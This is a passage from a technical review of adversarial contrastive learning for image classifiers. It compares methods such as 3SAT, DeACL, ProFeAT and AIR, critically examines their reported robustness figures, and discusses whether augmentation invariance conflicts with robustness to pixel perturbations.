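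The robustness that Addepalli and colleagues gained from AutoAugment seems to contradict DeACL, in which strong augmentation of the attacked images nearly eliminated robustness. The projection head can't explain the difference, because robust accuracy still rose from 24.66% to 27.13% when they used AutoAugment without adding a head to the student. The remaining possible explanations are the differences in dataset, network and augmentation recipe.

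### Attacking unaugmented images from the start

*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) returns to training one encoder in a single run. It keeps strong augmentation for self-supervised learning and attacks only the original photographs, as AdvCL's contrastive attack does. Unlike AdvCL, it matches each attacked photograph to its clean version rather than to the augmented views.

The self-supervised part is BYOL, with its online and target encoders. With x̃ and x̃⁺ for the two strongly augmented views and x for the original photograph, the objective is

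$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \ell(\tilde{x},\, \tilde{x}^+) + a(t) \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x,\, x + \delta), \qquad a(t) = \max\left(0,\, \frac{t - W}{T - W}\right)$$

where ℓ(u, v) is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the target's output for u and the online prediction for v. T is the total number of epochs, and W is the number of warm-up epochs, in which the adversarial weight a(t) stays at zero. After warm-up, the weight rises steadily towards 1. With T = 1000 and no warm-up, it is 0.25 at epoch 250.

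Gradually increasing the weight of the adversarial loss prevents collapse. Two heavily altered views of a bird differ much more than a photograph and its slightly perturbed copy. If the cosine similarities of these pairs are 0.7 and 0.99, their losses are 0.6 and 0.02. An encoder can make the adversarial loss even smaller by ignoring its input, and BYOL has no negatives to penalize this. Gowal and colleagues avoided matching clean and attacked versions directly in BYORL because of this risk. Training collapsed when Fang and colleagues gave the adversarial loss full weight from the start.

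On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 they used no warm-up, only the gradual rise. They varied the length of warm-up on CIFAR-100, with these results:

| Warm-up epochs, out of 1,000 | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.96% | 51.06% |
| 200 | 28.04% | 57.89% |
| 400 | 29.01% | 57.87% |
| 600 | 28.86% | 59.08% |
| 800 | 27.14% | 60.68% |

With 800 epochs of warm-up, adversarial training occupies only the last fifth of the run, and its average weight over the whole run is 0.1. Robust accuracy is still higher than when adversarial training starts immediately. This result, like DeACL, suggests that an encoder can first learn to represent images and then become robust in relatively few epochs. Fang and colleagues used 200 epochs for their main CIFAR-100 result, although 400 gave almost one more point of robustness.

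### Did the milder images produce the gain?

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 3SAT reached 49.73% robust accuracy and 89.14% standard accuracy with standard linear fine-tuning. The figures were 54.81% and 88.23% with adversarial linear fine-tuning, and 66.79% and 93.55% with adversarial full fine-tuning.

These scores don't isolate the effect of augmentation, because 3SAT differs from ACL in several other ways. It uses a BYOL loss without negatives, makes one attack per image instead of two, and changes the adversarial weight over time. It also drops dual batch normalisation, so clean and attacked images share all the encoder's layers.

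Normalisation turns out to have a very large effect. Fang and colleagues also trained 3SAT with separate layers and evaluated both sets with standard linear fine-tuning:

| Normalisation layers | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, clean set | 15.61% | 85.68% |
| Separate, adversarial set | 38.42% | 72.37% |
| Shared | 49.73% | 89.14% |

With separate layers, 3SAT was only 0.8 points more robust than ACL, even though it attacked unaugmented images. Sharing the layers added 11 points to its robust accuracy. The choice of images alone therefore can't explain most of 3SAT's lead. It may be what allows shared layers to work, though, since sharing them in ACL reduced both standard and robust accuracy by more than 9 points.

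The reversal may occur because the adversarial loss in 3SAT gives the encoder no information about which photographs are alike, and only the strongly augmented pairs do. If those pairs pass through separate layers, the adversarial layers may benefit little from what the encoder learns about classes. In ACL, both losses pull different views together, so both sets of layers receive this training.

BYOL is less likely to be the main cause. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train DeACL's teacher, the student reached 44.14% robust accuracy, compared with 45.31% when SimCLR trained the teacher. Addepalli and colleagues found the two about equally good as teachers for ProFeAT. But BYOL only supplies targets in those methods, so it could matter more in 3SAT, where it trains the robust encoder.

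Fang and colleagues tried attacking augmented images. The adversarial loss stayed high, standard accuracy collapsed and they counted the run as a failure. They conclude that augmentation makes the joint problem too hard. However, their formula for this run matches an attacked view to the other augmented view, whereas the normal method matches an attacked photograph to the same photograph without the perturbation. If the formula is right, the run changed both the augmentation and the pair the encoder has to match. Attacking a crop and matching it to the same crop without the perturbation would change only the augmentation.

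The failure isn't typical of BYOL either. BYORL also attacks strongly augmented views. When trained with five PGD steps, the number Fang and colleagues used, it kept high standard accuracy but had almost no robustness. Training with ten steps made it robust. More attack steps might therefore make the failed 3SAT run more robust, but it's unclear whether they would restore its standard accuracy.

### Is the 66.79% result believable?

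Adversarial full fine-tuning usually narrows the gap between encoders, but it widens the one between 3SAT and DynACL. They differ by 4.7 points with standard linear fine-tuning and by 16.3 points after full fine-tuning on the same labelled images.

The standard accuracy of 93.55% is equally surprising. Luo and colleagues cite 93.02% for ordinary supervised training without an attack. Adversarial training normally lowers standard accuracy substantially, and the other encoders in Fang and colleagues' comparison end at 78% to 82% after full fine-tuning. If the result is correct, 3SAT has removed almost all of the accuracy loss from adversarial training on this dataset.

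Fang and colleagues compare 3SAT with a supervised ResNet-18 from 2021, taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. That network scored 55.54% under AutoAttack, with 84.59% standard accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 58.09% under AutoAttack without extra images, using a network with three times as many weights. According to RobustBench, much larger supervised networks trained with extra images came within about a point of 3SAT's 66.79% in the same year. If 3SAT's score is right, a ResNet-18 can match networks many times its size. These figures don't show how 3SAT ranks against the best networks today.

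One argument for the result is that 3SAT barely disturbs the encoder's ordinary learning, so fine-tuning has a much better starting point, with 89.14% standard accuracy before any of the encoder's weights change. Robust accuracy also rises consistently with more labels, from 52.25% with 1% of them to 60.64% with 10% and 66.79% with all of them. Fang and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is hard to defeat through gradient masking, and found that 3SAT has a flatter loss landscape than DynACL++.

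A good starting point could explain faster fine-tuning and somewhat better accuracy. It does not as easily explain why fine-tuning adds 17 points of robustness to the frozen 3SAT encoder's score when it adds about 5 for DynACL. The frozen 3SAT encoder keeps 56% of its correct answers under attack, and the fine-tuned one keeps 71%.

An evaluation error could produce numbers like these. For example, many training programs standardise pixel values by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the full range for CIFAR-10. An attack limit of 8/255 applied after this step allows a change of only about 2/255 in the original image. Both standard and robust accuracy would then look unusually high. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but its text doesn't give a number for the attack limit used in evaluation. It also omits PGD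 results, a breakdown of AutoAttack and full fine-tuning results for the other two datasets.

The tables contain smaller mistakes. Fang and colleagues give RoCL's robust accuracy with adversarial linear fine-tuning as 8.72%, while Luo and colleagues report 29.69%. The lower figure is the one Luo and colleagues report for RoCL on CIFAR-100 with standard linear fine-tuning, so it looks like a copying error. The discrepancy doesn't affect 3SAT's score.

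The choice of baselines has a larger effect. Fang and colleagues claim a lead of 4.56 points with standard linear fine-tuning, but their main comparison omits DynACL++ and DeACL. The lead is 3.3 points over DynACL++ and 1.6 over the retrained DeACL. The linear result is easier to believe because another method with mild attacked images comes close to it, although 3SAT's standard accuracy is still 9 points higher.

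The claim that self-supervised adversarial training now beats supervised training also needs qualification, because full fine-tuning uses the label of every training image. The 66.79% is therefore a result for self-supervised pre-training followed by supervised adversarial training. Fang and colleagues give a public address for their code, and the simplest check would be to run AutoAttack on the fine-tuned network with independent evaluation code at several perturbation limits. Until someone confirms the figure, it shouldn't count as evidence that separating the images removes the trade-off.

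### Costs and remaining losses

The table compares ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with standard linear fine-tuning. Costs are for the complete pre-training process, relative to ACL.

| Method | Attacked image | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Cost relative to ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL, ImageNet pseudo-labels | Whole photograph | 42.57% | 80.85% | 3.2 to 4.8 times |
| DeACL, original | Mild | 45.31% | 80.17% | 0.17 times |
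| ProFeAT | AutoAugment | 47.02% | 81.68% | About 0.15 times |
| 3SAT | Whole photograph | 49.73% | 89.14% | 0.44 times |

(The ProFeAT figure comes from counting passes through the network, and the others from measured training times on different hardware. DeACL and ProFeAT cost about the same when measured in the same way.)

DeACL and ProFeAT need about 100 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 1,000 for ACL and DynACL, but their results depend heavily on the teacher. When Addepalli and colleagues trained the teacher for 100 epochs instead of 1,000, ProFeAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.41% to 20.86%, and its standard accuracy from 61.05% to 49.37%. Even with the 1,000-epoch teacher, the student's standard accuracy was almost 10 points below the teacher's 70.85%, so giving the two stages different images doesn't eliminate the loss of standard accuracy that comes with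 robustness.

The benefits of ProFeAT also vary with the network. A vision transformer with 86 million weights reached 65.08% standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 21.52% robust accuracy, about one percentage point below the ResNet-18's. The transformer's teacher was trained on ImageNet, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of network type.

### Which explanation do these methods support?

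AdvCL's comparison of views fits both causes that Luo and colleagues propose but can't distinguish between them, because attacking the whole photograph removes both. Attacked images no longer have a distribution gap, and their classes are no longer inseparable, since whole CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are too far apart for the attack to make them identical.

AdvCL has to match an attacked image to strongly augmented views, so that requirement alone doesn't prevent an encoder from becoming more robust. But the attacked image is a whole photograph, which contains everything that either crop shows, so it is probably easier to match than another small crop.

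DeACL and the warm-up results for 3SAT give more support to the optimisation argument. Both methods let the encoder learn useful representations before robustness becomes important. DeACL's second stage takes little compute, which suggests that much of adversarial contrastive learning is ordinary representation learning and doesn't need an attack.

ProFeAT's results are the hardest to explain by the distribution gap. AutoAugment makes the student's training images less like the test images, yet it improved robustness. So the benefit of extra variety can outweigh the harm of a wider gap, at least for a large network on a dataset with few images per class.

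## Are invariance to augmentation and robustness to perturbation opposed goals?

Contrastive learning and adversarial training ask the encoder for the same kind of behaviour: when an image changes in certain ways, its representation should hardly change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robustness as giving the same prediction for x and T(x), where T is a small change to the input, and invariance fits the same form with a different T. Write f for the encoder and d for the distance between two representations. The goals are then to make these two quantities small:

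$$\text{Invariance:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\; d\big(f(t(x)),\, f(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Robustness:}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Training only samples at random from the wide set of augmentations 𝒯, but it searches the attack's tiny set for the worst point.

An encoder's error on randomly sampled augmentations can be very different from its error on the worst one an attacker can find. If an encoder mishandles one in 50 crops of a bird image, its average error over crops is low, but an attacker who could choose the crop would succeed every time. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that random augmentation gave classifiers relatively little protection against the worst rotation or shift. Gradient-based attacks couldn't reliably find that worst case, so PGD is a poor way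 to search over augmentations.

### Neither property implies the other

Take images of only two pixels. A "bird" is (200, 50) and a "lorry" is (120, 110). The only augmentation is a mirror flip, which swaps the pixels, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. Three rules all label the original images correctly:

| Rule for "bird" | After a flip | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is above 240 | Correct, since the sums stay at 250 and 230 | Wrong, since the attack can reach 234 and 246 |
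| The left pixel is above 160 | Wrong for the bird, whose left pixel is now 50 | Correct, since the values stay above 192 or below 128 |
| The pixels differ by more than 75 | Correct, since the differences stay at 150 and 10 | Correct, since the attack reaches only 134 and 26 |

The sum is invariant but fragile, the left pixel is robust but not invariant, and the difference is both invariant and robust. Real encoders can, like the sum, be invariant but fragile. Addepalli and colleagues report that ProFeAT's SimCLR teacher, which had trained on strongly augmented views, had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

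A classifier can be both invariant to augmentation and robust to perturbation if no view of a bird lies within a distance of 16 of any view of a lorry. The nearest-image classifier from Yang and colleagues' proof, applied to views, would then have both properties. Views that leave out the object can break this condition, but it can still hold if every view shows the object.

### Exact invariance would help robustness

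Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, point out that flips, shifts and rotations move pixel values around without making a perturbation any larger. If f gives exactly the same output for x and T(x), whatever x is, then

$$f(x + \delta) = f\big(T(x+\delta)\big) = f\big(T(x) + T(\delta)\big)$$

An attack δ on the photograph therefore works exactly when the attack T(δ) works on the transformed photograph, and the classifier is equally robust on both.

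This argument extends to crops in only one direction. Enlarging a crop by averaging neighbouring pixels can't make a perturbation larger, so an encoder that was exactly invariant to a crop and robust around it would also be robust around the whole photograph, and the distribution gap would do no harm. But an invariant encoder that was robust around the photograph might not be robust around the enlarged crop, because an attacker can alter all 3,072 of the crop's values separately, including in patterns too fine to come from the hundred or so original pixels.

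Colour changes can rescale the perturbation. Raising brightness by 40% turns a change of 8 in the original image into a change of 11.2 in the brightened view, so robustness to changes of up to 8 in the brightened view guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 5.7 in the original.

No useful encoder is exactly invariant to the augmentations used in contrastive learning, though, because it would have to give a bird and a lorry the same representation whenever their images could be cropped to the same patch of sky. The equation no longer holds for approximate invariance, and Kamath and colleagues call the interplay between invariance and robustness subtle. Any conflict between the two goals has to come from invariance being only approximate.

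### Can a network become too invariant?

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for a real trade-off in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction but not the true class, so the model is too sensitive. They study the opposite failure, in which a small perturbation changes the true class but not the prediction. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that a robust model still classifies as a 3.

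The key quantity is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big\}$$

Here y is the true class of x, 𝒪 is the label a person would give, and ⊥ stands for images that nobody can label. Training against perturbations larger than ε\* makes the model ignore real changes of class. Training against perturbations smaller than ε\* avoids this, but the model may still misclassify images after larger changes that preserve the class, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see.

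Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which networks can resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit as far towards that image as a set limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a new class for 37% of the digits, and for 88% of those that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

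An undefended network matched human labels on 51% of the automatically generated examples that had changed class at a perturbation size of 0.4. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched them on 16%, although 0.4 was beyond its training limit. At 0.3, the figures were 33% for the undefended network and 0% for the adversarially trained one. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one.

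One model had a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no permitted perturbation changes the class.

This probably doesn't explain the losses in ACL. The usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is too small to make a bird look like another class. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used 32/255 to blend one class into another. However, they warn that even MNIST models trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended network, so a cautious limit isn't a complete safeguard.

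A wide set of augmentations can also make an encoder too invariant if some of them change the class or remove the object. But this excess invariance should lower standard accuracy first, and Luo and colleagues found that standard accuracy was highest at full augmentation strength.

The study also describes an artificial problem in which augmentation plays a more favourable role. One number determines the class but is reliable only for perturbations below 0.5. A second number has little to do with the class in general, but it happens to match the class in a cleaned-up dataset and resists perturbations up to 0.99. A classifier that relies on the second number therefore looks extremely robust for the wrong reason. Randomising that number through augmentation forces the classifier to use the first, which lowers its measured robustness to large perturbations.

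On MNIST, adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought the models closer to human judgement, though they still matched it less well than the undefended network did. So augmentation can lower robust accuracy by removing undesirable robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, there is probably little such robustness to remove.

The trade-off also concerns final decisions, whereas ACL trains a representation. Tramèr and colleagues mention evidence against a similar trade-off inside the network. Researchers can find images of different classes that produce nearly the same internal signals in ordinary networks, but such pairs are hard to find for robust networks.

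### Spatial against adversarial robustness

Kamath and colleagues study a conflict closer to the one in ACL, between robustness to random rotations or shifts and robustness to small pixel attacks. They measure spatial robustness by the rate of invariance, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random transformation.

*Can we have it all?* proves its theorem for an artificial problem with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong number, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak numbers with noise of standard deviation 1. The weak numbers have averages of ±2/√d, with signs that follow a pattern set by the class. With d = 10,000, each average is only ±0.02, too small for a single weak number to be useful, but adding them all up with the right signs gives the correct class about 97% of the time. A spatial transformation shifts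 the weak numbers around in a circle and leaves the strong one in place. According to the paper's supplement, the attack can be as small as 4/√d. In this example that is 0.04, which is enough to reverse the sign of every weak average.

Write a for accuracy under attack and s for accuracy on shifted inputs. The two halves of the theorem amount to one inequality:

$$a \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\, s$$

If p = 0.6, a classifier that is right on 90% of shifted inputs can be right on at most 40% of attacked ones, because high accuracy depends on the weak numbers, which the attack controls.

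However, the theorem limits accuracy on shifted inputs, not invariance, so it doesn't prove that invariance itself reduces robustness. A rule that uses only the strong number is perfectly invariant because shifts never change its output, and no attack of 0.04 can change it either. Its accuracy is p in both tests, which meets the bound exactly. The inequality therefore extends the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness to shifted images, an interpretation that Kamath and colleagues also offer.

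Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove something closer to a conflict between the two properties. In their version, a spatial attacker can move the strong number to any of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore those positions, but then it relies on weak numbers that pixel noise reverses. Or it can rely on the strong number, and then the spatial attacker can hide it. For any classifier, the average error over the two attacks is at least

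$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

which approaches guessing as N grows. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

The loss of robustness was much smaller on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several kinds of attack at once, each kind usually caused 5 to 10 percentage points more error than it did for a network trained against that kind alone. They also prove that mixing pixel noise with a spatial change is a stronger attack on certain linear classifiers than choosing one or the other. ACL trains on a similar mixture because it attacks views that are already cropped, although it draws the crops at random.

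### Do these results apply to crops and colour changes?

In Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, the conflict arises because the spatial change hides the strong cue, which pushes the classifier towards weak ones. Colour jitter could have a similar effect. An attack of size 8/255 can change a picture's average colour by at most 8/255, so overall colour is a cue that the attack can barely change, and training with jitter discourages the encoder from using it. A tiny crop removes the object's outline and leaves texture, which small perturbations can alter more easily. These effects would explain why standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls as augmentation gets stronger. But this is a conjecture, and the evidence on colour contradicts it, since BYORL's robustness hardly changed with the strength of colour distortion.

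Kamath and colleagues ran experiments on real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained classifiers on randomly rotated images without adversarial examples, each with a different maximum angle, from 30 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. As the maximum angle grew, the rate of invariance rose and robustness to PGD fell. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry showed the same pattern. Adversarial training with larger perturbation limits made networks more robust but progressively less invariant.

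That is good evidence for rotations, but they aren't among the usual contrastive augmentations, and these rotated images had black corners. For augmentations that are, Çağatan and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary self-supervised encoders, which became slightly less robust without colour distortion. They also compared two versions of MoCo, a contrastive method. The first lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, while the second, which had stronger augmentation and a better projection head, lost 52%. They credit the improvement mainly to the projection head, but the stronger augmentation didn't prevent it.

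*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) builds rotation and scale symmetry into a network's layers and reports better robustness without adversarial training. This doesn't contradict Kamath and colleagues' findings, because they kept the layers fixed and varied the augmentation. Scale symmetry is more relevant to ACL than rotation symmetry, because a resized crop changes the scale of everything in it.

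*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) penalises changes in the network's output under the worst rotation or shift. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this reduced errors under spatial attack by about a fifth compared with earlier augmentation-based methods. The gain shows that searching for the worst transformation works better than sampling transformations, but because it is in spatial robustness, it is little evidence about pixel attacks.

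*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to combining the goals. Training on attacks that were merely shifted or rotated did not change robustness, but training on attacks designed to keep working under such transformations raised it by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on a restricted version of ImageNet.

### Adding invariance to adversarial contrastive learning

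If invariance and robustness were opposed in ACL, training the encoder to be more invariant should make it less robust. Xu and colleagues trained for more invariance by adding a penalty, adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR), to both ACL and DynACL.

They justify it with a causal graph in which two independent factors produce an image, its content (such as the bird) and its style (such as the colour cast), and only content determines the class. The attack then produces the adversarial image from the original image and the network's current weights. Since there are no labels, the encoder learns to identify which photograph a view came from, as a stand-in for the class. They treat augmentation as an intervention that sets the style without changing the content, so it shouldn't affect how well the encoder can match an attacked view to its photograph.

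To turn this into a loss, let x be the original photograph, x₁ and x₂ its two augmented views, and x̃₁ and x̃₂ the attacked views. For view u, AIR calculates two shares over the images k in the batch, with f now including the projection head:

$$p_u = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f(x), f(\tilde{x}_u))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(f(x_k), f(\tilde{x}_{k,u}))/\tau)} \qquad q_u = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f(\tilde{x}_u), f(x_u))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(f(\tilde{x}_{k,u}), f(x_{k,u}))/\tau)}$$

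The share p_u measures how close the attacked view stays to its photograph, relative to the other images in the batch. The share q_u does the same for the attacked view and its clean version. The penalty adds up, over the batch,

$$\ell_{\text{AIR}} = \sum p_1 q_1 \log \frac{p_1 q_1}{p_2 q_2}$$

This example uses p alone, with a batch of one bird and one lorry and τ = 0.5. The first attacked view of the bird has a similarity of 0.8 to its photograph, and the second has 0.4. Both attacked views of the lorry have 0.6. The bird's share is 0.60 for the first view and 0.40 for the second, so the penalty is about 0.08. It would be zero if both views of the bird were equally close to the photograph. AIR therefore encourages equal distances, which is a weaker condition than equal representations.

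The full objective is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{ACL}} + \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{AIR}}(0) + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{AIR}}(\epsilon)$$

with both weights at 0.5. The middle term is the same penalty without an attack, which earlier researchers had used in ordinary contrastive learning.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that augmentation changes only style. A bluish cast is style, but a crop that leaves out the bird removes the content. Colour isn't always style either, since it may be part of what defines a species of flower.

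### What AIR gains

The table gives robust accuracy after standard linear fine-tuning, with standard accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ACL | ACL with AIR | DynACL | DynACL with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.39% (78.27%) | 38.89% (80.03%) | 45.05% (75.39%) | 45.17% (78.08%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.78% (45.70%) | 16.14% (49.75%) | 19.31% (45.67%) | 20.45% (46.84%) |
| STL-10 | 35.80% (67.90%) | 36.94% (68.91%) | 46.49% (69.59%) | 47.66% (72.30%) |

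Both accuracies rose in every case, so extra invariance didn't reduce robustness. The gains in robust accuracy are small, however, and the 0.12-point gain for DynACL on CIFAR-10 is negligible. Xu and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, so the variation between pre-training runs could easily be larger than that. The 2.7-point gain in standard accuracy shrinks to 0.7 points when measured against the 77.41% that Luo and colleagues report for DynACL.

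An ablation on ACL tests the two penalties separately. With only the clean penalty at weight 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 37.39% to 37.51%. At weight 1, it dropped to 37.04%, while standard accuracy rose by 0.9 points. With only the adversarial penalty at weight 0.5, robust accuracy reached 38.70% and standard accuracy 79.96%, nearly the full gain from AIR. Making clean views more invariant thus does little for robustness and may slightly harm it, while making the response to attacks more consistent across views helps a bit.

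On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AIR again raised accuracy throughout:

| Encoder | No corruption | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 78.27% | 76.57% | 71.78% | 62.78% |
| ACL with AIR | 80.03% | 78.55% | 73.33% | 64.28% |
| DynACL | 75.39% | 73.92% | 69.01% | 62.51% |
| DynACL with AIR | 78.08% | 76.62% | 70.16% | 63.29% |

For DynACL, the benefit shrank from 2.7 points on clean images to 0.8 at the most severe corruption level, so most of it is higher overall accuracy rather than better resistance to corruption.

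The results on individual corruptions make the causal explanation less convincing. If AIR taught the encoder to ignore style, the gains should be largest for changes in brightness and contrast, because both are in the augmentation recipe. At the most severe level, adding AIR improved DynACL by 0.7 points on brightness and 0.6 on contrast, compared with 2.0 on Gaussian noise, 3.2 on JPEG compression and 3.9 on fog. This could be because DynACL's schedule gives the two views almost the same colours late in training, so the penalty has little colour variation to act on.

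### Does annealing preserve the invariance learned early?

None of these studies directly measures whether DynACL's final encoder is still invariant to strong augmentation. The closest substitute is testing on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, corruption hurt DynACL's performance no more than ACL's, so there is no clear sign that annealing destroyed invariance.

Accuracy on corrupted images is an imperfect measure of invariance to augmentation, because most of the 15 corruption types, such as noise and blur, aren't among the training augmentations. The closest match is severe loss of contrast, where DynACL's accuracy was only 17.66%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues don't report ACL's accuracy there, which may be just as low. Someone could answer the question directly by measuring Kamath and colleagues' rate of invariance for crops and colour changes at several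 points in DynACL's training.

Two results give reason to expect some forgetting when training changes partway through. Kamath and colleagues trained networks adversarially and then with spatial augmentation, and also in the reverse order. In both cases the network lost much of what it had learned in the first stage. Addepalli and colleagues describe a case in which retraining a robust network on clean images removed essentially all of its robustness. DynACL avoids this loss of robustness because it continues adversarial attacks throughout training, but nothing in its last epochs protects invariance to strong crops.

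### Is the conflict in the goals or in the training?

The two goals are opposed if no encoder can have both properties, whatever its size and training. This is true for views in which the object is gone, but those views are a problem even without an attack. It is probably false for other views, because people recognise a cropped and recoloured bird, and a change of 8/255 doesn't confuse them. A function with both properties therefore exists for the views people can recognise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict can exist in an artificial problem, but not that photographs are like that problem.

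If the goals are compatible, the losses should shrink with more data, a larger network or a better training procedure. There is some evidence for each. Extra unlabelled images made BYORL much more robust under full-strength augmentation. In supervised training, CutMix improved both standard and robust accuracy in wide networks, while a small network gained robustness but lost standard accuracy. AIR raised both accuracies in ACL without changing the network or the data. None of these results shows the loss disappearing completely, so the goals could still conflict slightly.

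Studies differ on whether transformations should get harder or easier during training, probably because their tests differ. Kamath and colleagues got their best balance by attacking randomly transformed images and gradually making both the transformations and the attacks harder. DynACL gradually makes the transformations easier. Kamath and colleagues wanted a network that also copes with large rotations, so it had to finish training on them. Papers on ACL measure robust accuracy on upright, uncropped photographs, so an encoder can forget how to handle extreme crops without scoring lower. Finishing on nearly unaltered images could be the wrong choice for applications where the camera may tilt or the lighting may change.
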